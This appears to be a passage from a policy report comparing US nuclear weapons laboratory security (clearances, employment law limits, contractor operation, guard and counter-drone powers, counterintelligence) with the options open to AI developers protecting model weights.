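Published clearance times for the Department of Energy are patchy. *Department of Energy Shares FY25 Q2 Security Clearance Processing Metrics* (2025), from ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, gives an average of 239 days for Top Secret reinvestigations in early 2025 and 96 days for new Secret clearances. ClearanceJobs also reported that new Top Secret cases, the closest match for a first Q clearance, took 144 to 174 days in fiscal year 2024, but this counted only the fastest 90 percent. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, has found errors in the government's timing data, citing Department of Energy figures as one example.

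Pentagon contractors currently wait longer. In mid-2026 a new Top Secret clearance for a contractor's employee took 243 days on average, according to ClearanceJobs: 20 to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide. These figures include the slowest cases, so they are not directly comparable with the older ones. The investigation is no longer the longest stage, and hiring more investigators alone would not remove most of the delay.

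About 80 percent of people going through federal vetting start work before the final decision, based on quick initial checks. At a weapons laboratory, they would normally have no access to Restricted Data until that decision. The Atomic Energy Act lets the department make exceptions in the national interest. It also lets the department grant access before investigations finish if Congress declares war or an enemy attack causes a national disaster.

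These delays would be a problem for the plan behind the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, whose task force wants companies to be able to switch to Security Level 5 within six months of deciding to. At the 2026 average, a company that requested Top Secret clearances only after deciding to switch would get them about two months too late. It would need cleared staff, or a government sponsor willing to start the process, well before it knew it needed the protection.

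### What the law lets a private employer ask

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from using lie detectors. A company may not require or suggest a test, even if an engineer is willing to take one. One exemption lets a company ask an employee to take a polygraph when it is investigating a specific loss, such as from theft or industrial espionage. The employee must have had access to the stolen property, and the company must state in writing its reasonable grounds for suspicion. The employee can refuse, and the company needs other evidence before it can dismiss anyone over the result. California also forbids private employers to make a polygraph a condition of employment.

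A second exemption lets the federal government test contractors' employees for counterintelligence purposes, including those who do nuclear defense work for the Department of Energy. The government gives these tests, so a company can obtain them only through a government contract. Given the National Research Council's numbers, an AI developer probably loses little by being unable to screen all its staff this way. The lack of testing matters more in an investigation, when the developer has a few suspects and a specific question.

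The Americans with Disabilities Act would restrict a private employer that copied the Human Reliability Program. An employer may require a medical examination of current staff only if it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. A company might be able to show this for the few people who control its most dangerous systems, but would have much more trouble doing so for a whole research department.

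Companies have even less freedom to require citizenship. Under 8 U.S.C. 1324b, an employer with four or more staff may not refuse to hire someone for lacking citizenship if that person is a refugee, has asylum or is a recent permanent resident. Permanent residents lose this protection if they don't apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible, and people on temporary work visas don't have it. The law makes an exception where another law, a regulation, an executive order or a government contract requires citizenship. A laboratory can therefore advertise a Q-cleared post for citizens only, but an AI developer generally can't do the same for a commercial post for its own security reasons.

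Companies have got into trouble by assuming that export controls provide the exception. The Justice Department sued SpaceX in August 2023, alleging that it had turned away refugees and people with asylum by wrongly claiming that export rules required it to. Those rules treat both groups, and permanent residents, like citizens. The department dropped the case in February 2025, but the law has not changed.

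Employers may investigate a candidate's past, but if a company buys a background report, the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to tell the candidate in a separate document and get written permission. Before rejecting someone because of the report, the company must give them a copy so they have a chance to correct mistakes. Federal agencies, but not private companies, can avoid this last duty in a national security investigation if the agency's head makes certain written findings.

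California, where most of the leading developers have their headquarters, adds the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act. It applies when a company hires an outside firm to report on a candidate's character, reputation or way of life. The company must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written authorization, and let the candidate request a copy of the report. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* describes Senate testimony by Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organization that works against economic espionage. Lyons said these duties can stop companies from checking for foreign influence at all, and argued that candidates should not see a counterintelligence assessment of themselves.

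Letting an agent read the report is a real problem, because it reveals what the company noticed and missed. But "stop" is too strong, since the right to a copy applies to reports from outside firms. A company can have its own staff conduct interviews and withhold their notes, although it must usually hand over any public records they collect. California also relaxes the rules when an employer already suspects the person of wrongdoing. Congress could override the state law for a few sensitive AI posts, as Just Security suggests, and leave it in force for everyone else.

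Even if these rules changed, a company would not have the government's files. A commercial investigator can find a lawsuit or a false degree, but only the government is likely to know that a candidate's former professor recruits for a foreign intelligence service, or that the candidate's name came up in an intercepted message. A foreign service that plants an agent will choose someone with real degrees and no criminal record, so commercial checks are weakest against the attackers that Security Level 5 is meant to stop.

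### Vetting with consent

Within these limits, a company can still require employees to agree to closer checks before they get access to its weights. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues sorts every job into five sensitivity levels, with stricter requirements for jobs with more access. Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86" modeled on the government's form, and the company checks it against sources that private firms can lawfully use.

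| Sensitivity level | What the employee agrees to | Additional checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Confidentiality and monitoring | New screening every 18 months at level 1 |
| 3 | Reporting foreign contacts and limits on second jobs | Closer monitoring |
| 4 | Notice of travel, and a second person's approval for critical operations | Interviews with the employee and with references |
| 5 | Special rules for custodians of weights, and restrictions after leaving | The same interviews, intensive monitoring, and new screening every 13 months |

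Only people at level 5 may enter the most sensitive rooms without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. Everyone else, including staff at level 4, needs a level 5 escort throughout the visit. These rules do not depend on correctly predicting who is loyal, because a spy who passes every interview still has to steal the weights in front of a colleague or recruit that colleague.

The private screening is weaker than the government screening it is modeled on, because someone who lies on the private form will usually only lose the job, whereas lying on the government's form can lead to prison. Some of the restrictions on former employees may not hold up in court either, since California courts will not enforce a ban on working for a competitor. Thiergart and colleagues also leave open how to screen people who are not US citizens, and how much monitoring is feasible under California's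 privacy laws and an Illinois law on biometric data such as fingerprints.

Companies in other industries use technology control plans for foreign employees. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States is legally a deemed export to that person's country, and may need a license. A control plan sets out who may see the technology and how the company prevents others from seeing it. The Commerce Department looks for management commitment, physical and information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation in a plan. A chip manufacturer might let a foreign engineer work on packaging but block their access to files on a controlled production process.

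AI developers would have to adapt these plans, because a model can produce controlled information that nobody has stored in a file. An employee testing whether an unreleased model can help design a weapon might receive output that export law covers, even if the model itself is not controlled. Just Security recommends that AI developers log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs, instead of logging who opens which files, as companies in other industries do.

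It also proposes vetting employees according to their access. Most would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists. People who use unreleased models or run weapons-related tests would answer questions about travel, business interests and continuing contacts in certain countries. These questions come from the arms export rules, which use them for foreign companies that hold American defense data. The few people who could move raw weights would face questions based on the SEAD 4 guidelines, followed by continuous vetting. A company can apply the government's standards this way, but with much less information.

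### The case for a citizens-only rule, and its cost

The weapons laboratories reserve Q-cleared posts for citizens, and an AI developer might want to do the same if the law allowed it. A foreign government has more power over its own nationals than over Americans. It can refuse to renew a passport or threaten relatives at home, and China's 2017 intelligence law requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work. American investigators also find it harder to check someone's background in a country that won't cooperate. A citizenship rule is easy to apply, and a candidate can't avoid it by being persuasive.

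It would exclude many of the people who build the models. Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that in July 2023 about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. It also cites a finding by MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked AI talent, that 38 percent of researchers at leading AI conferences had a first degree from China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. If American companies turned these researchers away, some would work for foreign competitors, including Chinese ones.

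These percentages overstate how many people a citizens-only rule would exclude, because many foreign-born researchers have become citizens and some Americans studied abroad. The companies do not publish the citizenship of their staff, so outsiders don't know the real number. Still, LawAI, a research group on law and AI, warns in *Building AI Surge Capacity* that clearance rules would exclude a significant part of the country's AI experts in a national emergency. Rules on past drug use would exclude or discourage others, especially in Silicon Valley.

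Citizenship is also a poor guide to loyalty. Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI were born in the United States, held high clearances and spied for Moscow for years. A rule against foreign nationals would not have excluded either man. Ames also passed two polygraph tests while he was spying.

The harm a citizens-only rule would do to a company depends mostly on what the company is trying to protect. Only a small group needs to handle raw weights, and a company could probably fill those posts with citizens without losing much research talent. But the researchers who invent training methods necessarily know them, so a rule protecting those methods would apply to much of the research staff.

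### One researcher, two applications

Suppose an AI researcher grew up in Shanghai and became a US citizen ten years ago. The researcher's parents still live in Shanghai, and a brother works for a state-owned telecommunications company. The researcher applies for a job with access to model weights at a developer in San Francisco, and for a job at Los Alamos that requires a Q clearance.

The developer can ask about close foreign contacts, travel and money from abroad, as long as it asks every candidate for the post the same questions. It can confirm the researcher's degrees and previous jobs. It may find the brother's employer on a public website, but it has no reliable way to learn whether Chinese intelligence has approached the brother, or whether the FBI already has a file on the researcher. If an outside firm writes a report on the family's connections, the researcher can get a copy.

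Refusing to hire the researcher would be legally risky. The researcher could sue for national-origin discrimination, and the company would have to convince a court that it had acted on specific ties and not on ancestry. Federal discrimination law's exception for security requirements covers only those that a statute or executive order imposes. The company's safer choice is to hire the researcher under the same rules as everyone else at that level: a second person in the room, notice of foreign travel, and no way for one person to copy the weights. It could also offer a post with less access, but it would have to be able to defend its reason in the same way.

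At Los Alamos the researcher lists the same relatives on the government's form, where a deliberate omission would be a crime. Investigators can search intelligence files for the brother as well as the researcher. Under the foreign influence guideline, relatives in China are a concern but do not automatically disqualify anyone. Officials would consider how close the family is, what the brother's job involves, and whether the researcher's ties to the United States are strong enough to outweigh pressure on the family. If they can't find out enough about the researcher's years in Shanghai, the department can stop processing the application for that reason alone.

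Officials must refuse the clearance if they still have doubts after weighing all this. The researcher can ask for a hearing and appeal to the panel, but under *Egan* a court is very unlikely to reconsider the merits. The department accepts that it may reject someone who would never have betrayed anything. A private developer may never find out that the government has good reason to distrust someone it hired.

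The answers would change with the researcher's legal status.

| Status of the researcher | Job with access to weights | Q-cleared post |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen | The company may hire without an export license | Eligible, after a review of the family ties |
| Recent permanent resident | The company may hire without an export license, and may not demand citizenship unless a law or government contract requires it | Not eligible |
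| Chinese national on a temporary visa | The company may hire, but needs a license before releasing controlled technology | Not eligible |

In the last case, the company would have to obtain a license for that researcher before giving them access to the controlled work. License exceptions cover nationals of some partner countries, but not Chinese nationals. If the work could produce information controlled under the stricter arms export rules, the government's policy is to refuse licenses for Chinese nationals, so the company would have to give the researcher other work. The government can also widen these limits suddenly, as it did in an export-control letter to Anthropic in June 2026.

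On the five-step scale, vetting employees with their consent is at step one, since a company can arrange it by contract. A Q clearance is at step two because it needs a government sponsor. A sponsor can request one only for work that requires classified access, and the weights of a commercial model are not classified. A developer that demanded a clearance for such a job anyway would exclude permanent residents and risk a discrimination claim. Federal vetting of staff for ordinary commercial jobs needs at least step three, where a presidential memorandum of June 2026 already offers some help. A developer would need an act of Congress, at step four, to screen staff by polygraph or to withhold a background report that California law entitles them to see.

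## Government ownership of sites, computers and results

Clearances determine who may work with nuclear secrets. The government also owns the laboratories, their computers and the files on them. An AI developer is often in a weaker position because its weights are on rented machines in another company's building.

### A laboratory that the government owns and a company runs

Officials describe the weapons laboratories as government-owned and contractor-operated. The arrangement dates from 1943, when the Army built Los Alamos and the University of California agreed to run it. Some of the physicists the project wanted had objected to becoming soldiers but would work for a university. The government still decides what work it wants and pays the costs, and the contractor manages the work for a fee. The current contractor at Los Alamos is Triad, which is made up of the University of California,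 the Texas A&M University System and the Battelle Memorial Institute. The NNSA has extended Triad's contract to November 1, 2028, according to Defense Daily's *LANL Prime Is Latest To Have Entire Option Package Picked Up*.

A laboratory contractor's security duties come largely from two standard clauses in the Department of Energy Acquisition Regulation (DEAR), the department's purchasing rules. The 2002 wording of DEAR 952.204-2, printed in the Department of Energy's *Solicitation Provisions and Contract Clauses*, makes the contractor responsible for safeguarding classified information, nuclear material and other department property. DEAR 970.5204-2 requires the contractor to follow a list of department directives attached to the contract. The government's contracting officer can change this list without the contractor's agreement, but must first give the contractor a chance to explain what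 the change would cost. The Department of Energy's *List of Applicable Laws and Regulations (List A)/DOE Directives (List B)* (2026) shows that the contract for the Savannah River laboratory uses DEAR 970.5204-2 together with another clause, DOE-H-7017.

NNSA's *List of Applicable Directives* (2025) sets out the orders that bind Triad, on subjects from accident investigations to official travel. These are the main ones for protecting secrets on computers, with one that NNSA (2026) added in January:

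| Order | Subject | Date of this version | Added to the Los Alamos contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOE O 205.1D | Cybersecurity | April 2024 | October 2024 |
| NNSA SD 205.1A | NNSA's baseline for cybersecurity | April 2025 | July 2025 |
| DOE O 470.4C | Security planning | December 2024 | July 2025 |
| DOE O 470.1A | Management of security programs | December 2024 | January 2026 |
| DOE O 471.6 | Information security | August 2023 | July 2024 |
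| DOE O 473.1A | Physical protection | August 2021 | December 2021 |
| DOE O 473.2A | Guard forces | August 2021 | December 2021 |

One weakness of governing by contract is that Triad does not have to follow an order from headquarters until the NNSA adds it to the contract. For the orders in the table, this took between three and thirteen months.

The department's directives can also bind other companies that work on its sites. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Contract clause* requires their contracts to include a similar term, DEAR 952.204-78, when the directives apply to the work. It gives information technology and cybersecurity as examples. An AI company that sent engineers to maintain a model inside a laboratory could therefore be bound by the department's rules while they were there.

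A developer can write its own security rules into contracts with suppliers and with the cloud company that houses its computers, but it would have trouble getting the right to change those rules whenever it liked. Anthropic has relied heavily on data centers belonging to Amazon and Google, and OpenAI on Microsoft's. Those cloud companies have many other customers and would not want to rebuild a site each time one customer revised its security policy.

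### Who approves a classified computer

Before a computer at Los Alamos can process secrets, a federal employee called the authorizing official has to accept the risk in writing. Laboratory staff first describe what information the machine will hold and how much harm its loss would do. They then choose and set up protections to match, such as encryption, locked rooms and separation from other networks. Assessors test the protections and list any weaknesses.

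The official can approve the machine, with or without conditions, or refuse, and can withdraw approval if later monitoring finds a serious problem. Triad can't approve its own classified computers.

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues gives the equivalent decision to the company's own security chief. That person may know the systems better than a federal official would, but reports to executives who may want to train or release the next model quickly. A company could reduce this conflict of interest by having the security chief report to the board, or by giving an outside assessor a contractual right to stop a launch. The board could still cancel either arrangement if it became expensive, whereas Triad cannot dismiss the NNSA's official.

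A company can get federal approval for computers that hold classified information if a government sponsor brings the company into classified work. The approval would not cover the machines that store its commercial model weights, because those weights are not classified.

### What happens to a contractor that fails

The department can cut a contractor's fee for failing to protect classified information. Its standard fee clause for laboratory contracts, DEAR 970.5215-3, sorts these failures into three degrees. The most serious can cost a contractor between 26 and 100 percent of its fee for the period, and the least serious up to 10 percent. The government can also end the contract early or choose another contractor when it expires.

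The University of California experienced most of this at Los Alamos. It had run the laboratory for 60 years without having to compete for the contract. In April 2003, after a series of management failures, Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham announced that the department would open the contract to other bidders. In July 2004 the laboratory reported two disks of classified data missing, and its director halted almost all work, some of it for months. Investigators concluded that the disks had never existed, although staff had created bar codes for them and entered them in the inventory. The NNSA still cut the university's fee by $5.1 million over that year's safety and security failures, because without a reliable inventory the laboratory couldn't tell whether a disk had been stolen.

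A new company, Los Alamos National Security, took over in June 2006. That October, police searching a trailer in a drug case found classified documents that a subcontractor's employee had taken home from the laboratory. The Energy Secretary asked the head of the NNSA to resign, and in 2007 the department proposed fines of $3 million for the university and $300,000 for the new company.

Changing the contractor did not immediately fix security. The change was also limited, because most of the staff stayed and the University of California was a leading partner in the new company, as it is in Triad. But the weapon designs and computers stayed in place throughout, and the government put a new company in charge without having to buy or seize anything.

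Nobody outside an AI company can remove the developer while keeping its models in place. That would take government ownership. If a foreign state steals a developer's weights, shareholders may replace the chief executive and customers may leave, but the same company still holds the weights and goes on training the next model. The developer itself can dismiss a firm it hired to guard or run a data center, which needs only a contract.

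### Who owns what the staff produce

Under the department's standard data clause, DEAR 970.5227-2, the government owns the technical data and software that a laboratory contractor first produces under its contract. If a Triad scientist writes a program that simulates a warhead, Triad can't keep the program when the contract ends.

The rules for inventions are looser. Federal law often lets universities and other nonprofit contractors keep the patents, with a free license for the government, but the department may keep patents from weapons programs. The Atomic Energy Act, as printed in the U.S. Code, also preserves the government's right to demand the patents on inventions made with federal research money.

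An AI developer can own its work without any government action, because its employment contracts normally give it the code, weights and inventions that its staff produce. But ownership protects a secret only if the owner wants to keep it. Triad, the contractor that runs Los Alamos, cannot sell warhead designs because it does not own them. A company that owns its weights can publish them, sell copies or install them in a customer's data center, and it may have commercial reasons to do so.

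### Guards and trespassers

Triad's guards are contractor employees, but section 2201(k) of title 42 of the U.S. Code lets the department authorize them to carry guns and make arrests without a warrant. A guard can arrest someone only if the guard sees the person commit a federal crime or has reasonable grounds to believe that the person has committed a federal felony. The guard must make the arrest at the scene or while the person is fleeing directly from it.

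The law also limits guards' arrests to crimes under the Atomic Energy Act and crimes concerning government property in the custody of the department or its contractor. Department of Energy (2015) stressed the same limit when explaining its rule, Part 1047, and FindLaw's text of that rule requires that felonies such as arson involve government property. A guard could arrest a visitor for stealing a government hard drive or for an offense involving Restricted Data. A guard with the same powers would usually have no federal ground for arresting someone who stole a private company's weights from the company's own server.

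Part 1047 allows deadly force only in extreme necessity, once lesser means have failed or when a guard can't reasonably use them. FindLaw's text lists the permitted purposes:

- to defend the guard against imminent death or serious injury;
- to prevent a serious attack on other people;
- to stop the theft, sabotage or unauthorized control of a nuclear weapon;
- to stop the same acts against larger quantities of nuclear material;
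- to catch someone who has committed one of these offenses, or who is escaping with a weapon or otherwise poses a serious threat to life.

The list does not include classified information, so guards may chase and arrest an unarmed spy who is running for the gate with a disk of warhead designs, but they may not shoot merely to save the disk. Deadly force, the strongest physical power at the laboratories, therefore protects bombs and plutonium, and an AI developer without it is no worse off in guarding a file.

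A developer can also hire armed guards, but they work under state law. In California, they need state permits to work as guards and to carry guns, and they have only a private citizen's power of arrest. They may arrest someone who commits a crime in front of them. They may also arrest someone for a felony they did not see, but only if the felony actually took place, whereas a laboratory guard needs only reasonable grounds to believe it did. A private guard who gets this wrong may face a lawsuit for false imprisonment, so most companies would tell guards to call the police.

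Private control of a building is enough for many other measures. A company can refuse entry to anyone without a reason to be there and build rooms with no outside network connection. Within the limits of state privacy law, it can also require people to agree to searches of their bags and phones as a condition of entry. If a visitor refuses, the company can turn them away, and if an employee refuses, it can suspend their access or dismiss them.

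Trespassing at a weapons laboratory is a federal offense. Under Part 860 of the department's regulations, anyone who deliberately enters without permission faces a fine of up to $5,000. If the site has a fence, wall or other barrier, the maximum rises to $100,000 and a year's imprisonment, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Violations and penalties*. The rule applies only where the department has posted a notice of the prohibition and the penalties (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). In California, ordinary trespass usually carries no more than six months in jail. Neither penalty would do much to deter a foreign intelligence service, but a trespass law lets guards or police arrest an intruder at the fence, before anyone has to prove what the intruder came to steal.

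Congress has extended some of these protections to private property. The trespass section, 42 U.S.C. 2278a, also covers sites that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses, such as commercial power stations. Separately, *Use of firearms by security personnel* (U.S. Code, 2014) can exempt security staff, including guards at private licensed nuclear sites, from ordinary gun laws such as limits on machine guns. Congress could pass similar laws for AI data centers without the government buying any of them.

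### Drones

A drone can photograph a site, carry a radio receiver close to a wall to pick up signals from the computers inside, or drop explosives on a transformer. The NNSA can act against drones at its own sites, an authority that its *Counter Unmanned Aircraft Systems* traces to the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2017. The document also describes zones up to 400 feet high over designated sensitive sites where drones may not fly.

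The current version of the U.S. Code's *Protection of certain nuclear facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft*, from December 2025, lets the Secretary of Energy track a drone by intercepting its control signals, jam those signals, take over the drone, or destroy it with reasonable force. The section applies "notwithstanding any provision of title 18", the federal criminal code, and has no expiry date. It covers sites that the Secretary has identified for this purpose and that are either weapons laboratories or production plants, or are "owned by or contracted to" the NNSA.

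A company that took the same measures against drones could be committing federal crimes. Drones count as aircraft, so shooting one down can be a felony under the aircraft sabotage law. Federal communications law forbids private jamming, and intercepting a drone's control link may violate the wiretap laws.

Even watching for drones carries some legal risk. In July 2026 the Justice and Homeland Security departments issued a rule on police action against drones. It lists cameras, acoustic sensors and radar as methods that need no special authority, but leaves out radio detection. *Comments on the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice* (Crenshaw and Roberti, 2026) asks the government to confirm that companies may use radio equipment to find a drone's position. Crenshaw and Roberti wrote it for the US Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses that want to do this.

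The same defense law of December 2025 opened another route by giving trained state and local police the power to stop drones, including over critical infrastructure. This power lasts until December 31, 2031, and the Department of Homeland Security's own authority lasts until September 30, 2031, according to *Drone Mitigation Authorities Included for State and Local Law Enforcement*, a bulletin from AAAE, an association of airport executives. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains that police must use federally approved equipment and report any action within 48 hours. Crenshaw and Roberti count only 46 agencies that had staff with the required training by July 2026, so a data center's local police may well be unable to help.

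A company can also seek a flight restriction over its site to keep law-abiding pilots away, but at present it needs a government sponsor to get one, according to Venable's *FAA Releases Section 2209 Proposed Rule on Drone Flight Restrictions* (2026). In May 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration proposed letting owners of critical infrastructure apply directly for restrictions lasting up to five years. FAA (2026) estimated costs for a scenario in which more than 9,000 sites obtain restrictions. The proposal covers 16 sectors, including information technology, but each applicant must show that damage or disruption at its site would have a debilitating effect on a region or the whole country.

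That test does not suit a company worried about theft, because if a foreign state copies the weights, the data center keeps working and the harm comes from what the thief does elsewhere. The agency would also publish most applications for public comment, revealing where the sensitive sites are. An ordinary restriction would still let some commercial drones cross the area if they broadcast their identity and notify the site. A stricter type would exclude them, but a private site would generally need a federal security or defense agency to back its application.

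The proposed rule gives owners no power to enforce a restriction themselves. In April 2026 Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill that would let trained operators of certain high-risk sites act against drones. Venable's list of sites the bill must cover includes nuclear power stations and major parts of the electricity grid, so a data center would be covered only if the Secretary of Homeland Security added it. Congress has also ordered a study of whether owners of critical infrastructure should have such powers if the police can't protect them, according to Woods Rogers' *SAFER SKIES Act Expands Domestic Counter-Drone Authority*. Federal agencies are still working out how to use the powers they have. In November 2026 they signed an agreement on protecting civilian safety during counter-drone operations, after a surge of flights over sensitive sites, according to Vincent's *Agencies agree to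 counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (2026).

### Whether the government has to own the site

The wording of these laws suggests that government ownership is not always required. The guard statute applies at sites "owned by or contracted to the United States", and the NNSA's drone law uses almost the same words. A private building with the right government contract could qualify under either, though the drone law also requires the Secretary of Energy to identify it. The table gives the earliest step on the five-step scale that would provide each power.

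| Laboratory power | What an AI developer has now | Earliest step |
|---|---|---|
| Security rules written into the operating contract | Whatever its landlord and suppliers will accept | 1, contract |
| Ownership of data and inventions | The same, through employment contracts | 1, contract |
| Federal approval of computers | Approval by its own security chief | 2, sponsor, for computers holding classified information |
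| Restrictions on drone flights | None without a sponsor | 2, sponsor |
| Guards with federal arrest authority | Guards with powers under state law | 2, sponsor, for government property at a contracted site; 4, statute, for the company's own weights |
| Power to disable drones | Help from police, if they have the training | 2, sponsor, if the NNSA contracts the site and federal officials control the response; 4, statute, for the company's own use |
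| Federal trespass law | State trespass law | 4, statute, for a wholly private site |
| Power to replace the developer and keep its models | None | 5, government ownership |

The government can also impose strict conditions on a private company by controlling something the company needs. The eCFR's *Permits for Access to Restricted Data* lets American companies apply for Restricted Data about civil uses of nuclear energy. Applicants must disclose foreign ownership, and every employee who sees the data needs a clearance. A company with access to data on isotope separation must also report technical results every quarter and license its inventions to the government at a reasonable price. The permits do not cover Top Secret information or anything about weapon design.

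An AI developer has less reason to accept such terms, because it creates its own weights and doesn't need a permit to see them. The government would have to offer something else the company wants, such as contracts, threat intelligence or legal protection. Otherwise, Congress would have to make the terms compulsory.

Even a company that accepted strict conditions would have to pay for them. The government reimburses Triad's security costs, so Triad gains little by skimping on guards. A developer pays for guards and isolated rooms with money it could have spent on training models, and its shareholders may object if competitors spend less. Its customers want fast access to the best model over the internet, which the strictest security rules forbid. Its landlord's technicians may have keys to the building and administrator access to the machines. The developer can bargain with its shareholders,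 customers and landlord, but at Los Alamos the government can order a security measure and pay for it.

### The argument over government ownership of AI facilities

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the best-known cases for a government AI project in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that no start-up could protect superintelligent AI from foreign intelligence services, and that a technology with so much military power should answer to an official chain of command. He predicted that some kind of government project would exist by 2027 or 2028, perhaps as a partnership with the companies rather than outright nationalization. Nevo's proposal for government-owned data centers is narrower, since it rests mainly on the cost of security and companies' weak incentive to pay for it.

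Contracts alone don't correct that weak incentive, but the government could correct it without public ownership by paying private companies to meet Security Level 5 and inspecting them for compliance. Public ownership has the advantage that a company can't abandon the arrangement when its commercial plans change.

Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, told Tschirhart and Stockton that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would go to a start-up instead. During the war, Los Alamos housed its scientists behind fences and cut them off from the outside world, but no rival company was building bombs and offering them better pay. If only small groups need to work under the strictest rules, as Nevo argues, Ball's objection matters much less for protecting model weights, although those few people would still have to be willing to live where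 the secure site is.

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson objected in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that merging the leading developers into one project would concentrate too much power, and they doubted that the security gains were certain enough to justify it. That danger is greater if the project belongs to a government that already controls the army and the police. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that an all-out government race to superintelligence would alarm China and could provoke sabotage.

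Both warnings apply more to a single national project than to government ownership of buildings. The NNSA could own several secure data centers and let competing developers keep their weights in them, each with its own staff and locked area. Companies would still worry about giving one landlord control over all of them, especially one that also regulates them and buys their products. Congress could limit the government's right to inspect or use the models, but companies would have to trust officials to respect those limits in an emergency.

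Government ownership would also do little to protect a model while the public is using it. Nevo told Tschirhart and Stockton that there was no reliable way to keep people from extracting sensitive information, including the weights, from an AI system connected to the internet. A rival can also train a smaller model to imitate a larger one's answers without access to the site. The case for a government site is therefore strongest for unreleased models.

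Such a site would do less to protect training methods, because most of the researchers who know them would still work elsewhere. Keeping the methods secret would mean extending the restrictions to the research staff, and Ball's objection would then apply in full.

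## Federal counterintelligence offices and company insider-risk teams

The weapons laboratories have counterintelligence officers to find employees who secretly work for a foreign state, because guards and locked rooms do little to stop someone who is authorized to be inside. These officers can use intelligence from US agencies and must call in the FBI when they suspect espionage. AI companies have started hiring people from the same agencies, but a former CIA officer who joins a company no longer has access to the CIA's files.

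### The Energy Department's own spy-catchers

The Department of Energy's Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence is part of the US intelligence community, along with the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA). The U.S. Code's *Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence* establishes the office and puts it under the National Intelligence Program, the intelligence community's shared budget. The Secretary of Energy appoints its director with the agreement of the Director of National Intelligence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Energy's Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence (OICI)* (2024). The office has nearly 30 branches around the country and supports all 17 department national laboratories, including the three that design weapons.

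The Department of Energy (2026) approved an order on February 23 that sets out the office's duties and replaces one from 1992. The senior counterintelligence officer at Los Alamos works for the contractor, Triad, but also reports to the office's director in Washington, who has a say in whom Triad appoints to the post and keeps in it. An AI company's head of insider risk usually reports only to the company's own executives.

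Much of the officers' work is routine. Before laboratory staff travel to a country on the department's sensitive list, an officer briefs them on how a foreign intelligence service might approach them, and afterwards asks whom they met. A physicist going to lecture in Beijing might learn that recruitment often starts with a friendly host who asks very specific questions.

The officers also assess the risk of letting foreign nationals visit a laboratory or work on its unclassified projects. They can object to a visitor but can't veto one. If an officer and the site's federal manager disagree, the case goes to a senior headquarters official, who makes the final decision after meeting with the laboratory's director and the heads of the counterintelligence office.

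The laboratories also ask the intelligence agencies for help mainly through this office. If the NSA intercepts a message in which a foreign officer discusses a Livermore engineer, the office can receive the report, check whether the engineer has declared the contact, and warn or investigate the engineer. The office's director also runs the department's insider-threat program, which looks for warning signs among the department's staff and contractors.

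### Where the office's powers stop and the FBI's begin

Under the Department of Energy's order, the office collects information openly and from public sources. Its officers can question staff and examine the laboratory's records, but they can't tap an employee's home telephone.

The FBI can wiretap a suspected foreign agent if it gets a court order. The General Accounting Office's *FBI Intelligence Investigations* explains that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 was the first law to authorize wiretaps for intelligence investigations inside the United States, and that it created a special court to approve them. The Justice Department takes the FBI's application to the court, which must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The hearing is secret, and most targets never learn of it.

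Under 50 U.S.C. 3381, *Coordination of counterintelligence activities*, the head of a department must tell the FBI immediately of any sign that someone may have disclosed classified information to a foreign power. The department must consult the FBI before taking its own steps to find the source. If the FBI investigates, the department must give its agents complete access to employees and records.

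In return, the FBI must tell a department about espionage information that concerns its people or secrets, and explain in writing how the department's plans might affect an investigation. The department's head uses that assessment to decide whether to leave a suspect in place. Removing the suspect protects the secrets, but it also warns the suspect and anyone working with them.

None of these duties applies to a private company. They fall on the executive branch and begin when classified information leaks, and commercial model weights aren't classified. A developer can report a suspected spy to the FBI but doesn't have to, and the FBI doesn't have to tell the developer what it knows.

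Congress passed the original version in October 1994, eight months after the FBI arrested Aldrich Ames. It required the FBI to consult a department only if a leak had already been reported. Congress removed that condition in December 1999 and, a year later, added the rules about leaving a suspect in place.

### The W88 and Wen Ho Lee

In 1995 an informant gave the CIA a Chinese document, dated 1988, that described features of the W88, a compact American warhead designed at Los Alamos for submarine-launched Trident missiles. The CIA later concluded that Chinese intelligence had sent the informant, but American officials still believed the document contained stolen secrets. An Energy Department inquiry led the FBI to Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist who worked on weapons simulation codes and was a naturalized US citizen born in Taiwan. The FBI opened a full investigation in 1996.

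The investigation of Lee went slowly. In 1997 Justice Department lawyers judged the evidence against him too weak and did not send the FBI's surveillance request to the special court. That year the FBI's director told the Energy Department that it no longer needed to leave Lee in place for the sake of the investigation, but Lee kept his access to weapons secrets until December 1998.

In February 1998, President Clinton issued Presidential Decision Directive 61, which split the Energy Department's combined intelligence office in two, according to the Congressional Research Service. A senior FBI official was to lead the new Office of Counterintelligence, with direct access to the Energy Secretary and the FBI director.

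A House committee under Representative Christopher Cox then made the matter a national scandal. In its report, published in May 1999, the committee concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads, including the W88. The intelligence agencies had been more cautious in a damage assessment a month earlier. They concluded that China had obtained secrets by espionage and had probably developed its weapons faster as a result, but they could not determine how much of its progress came from spying and how much from published material and its own research.

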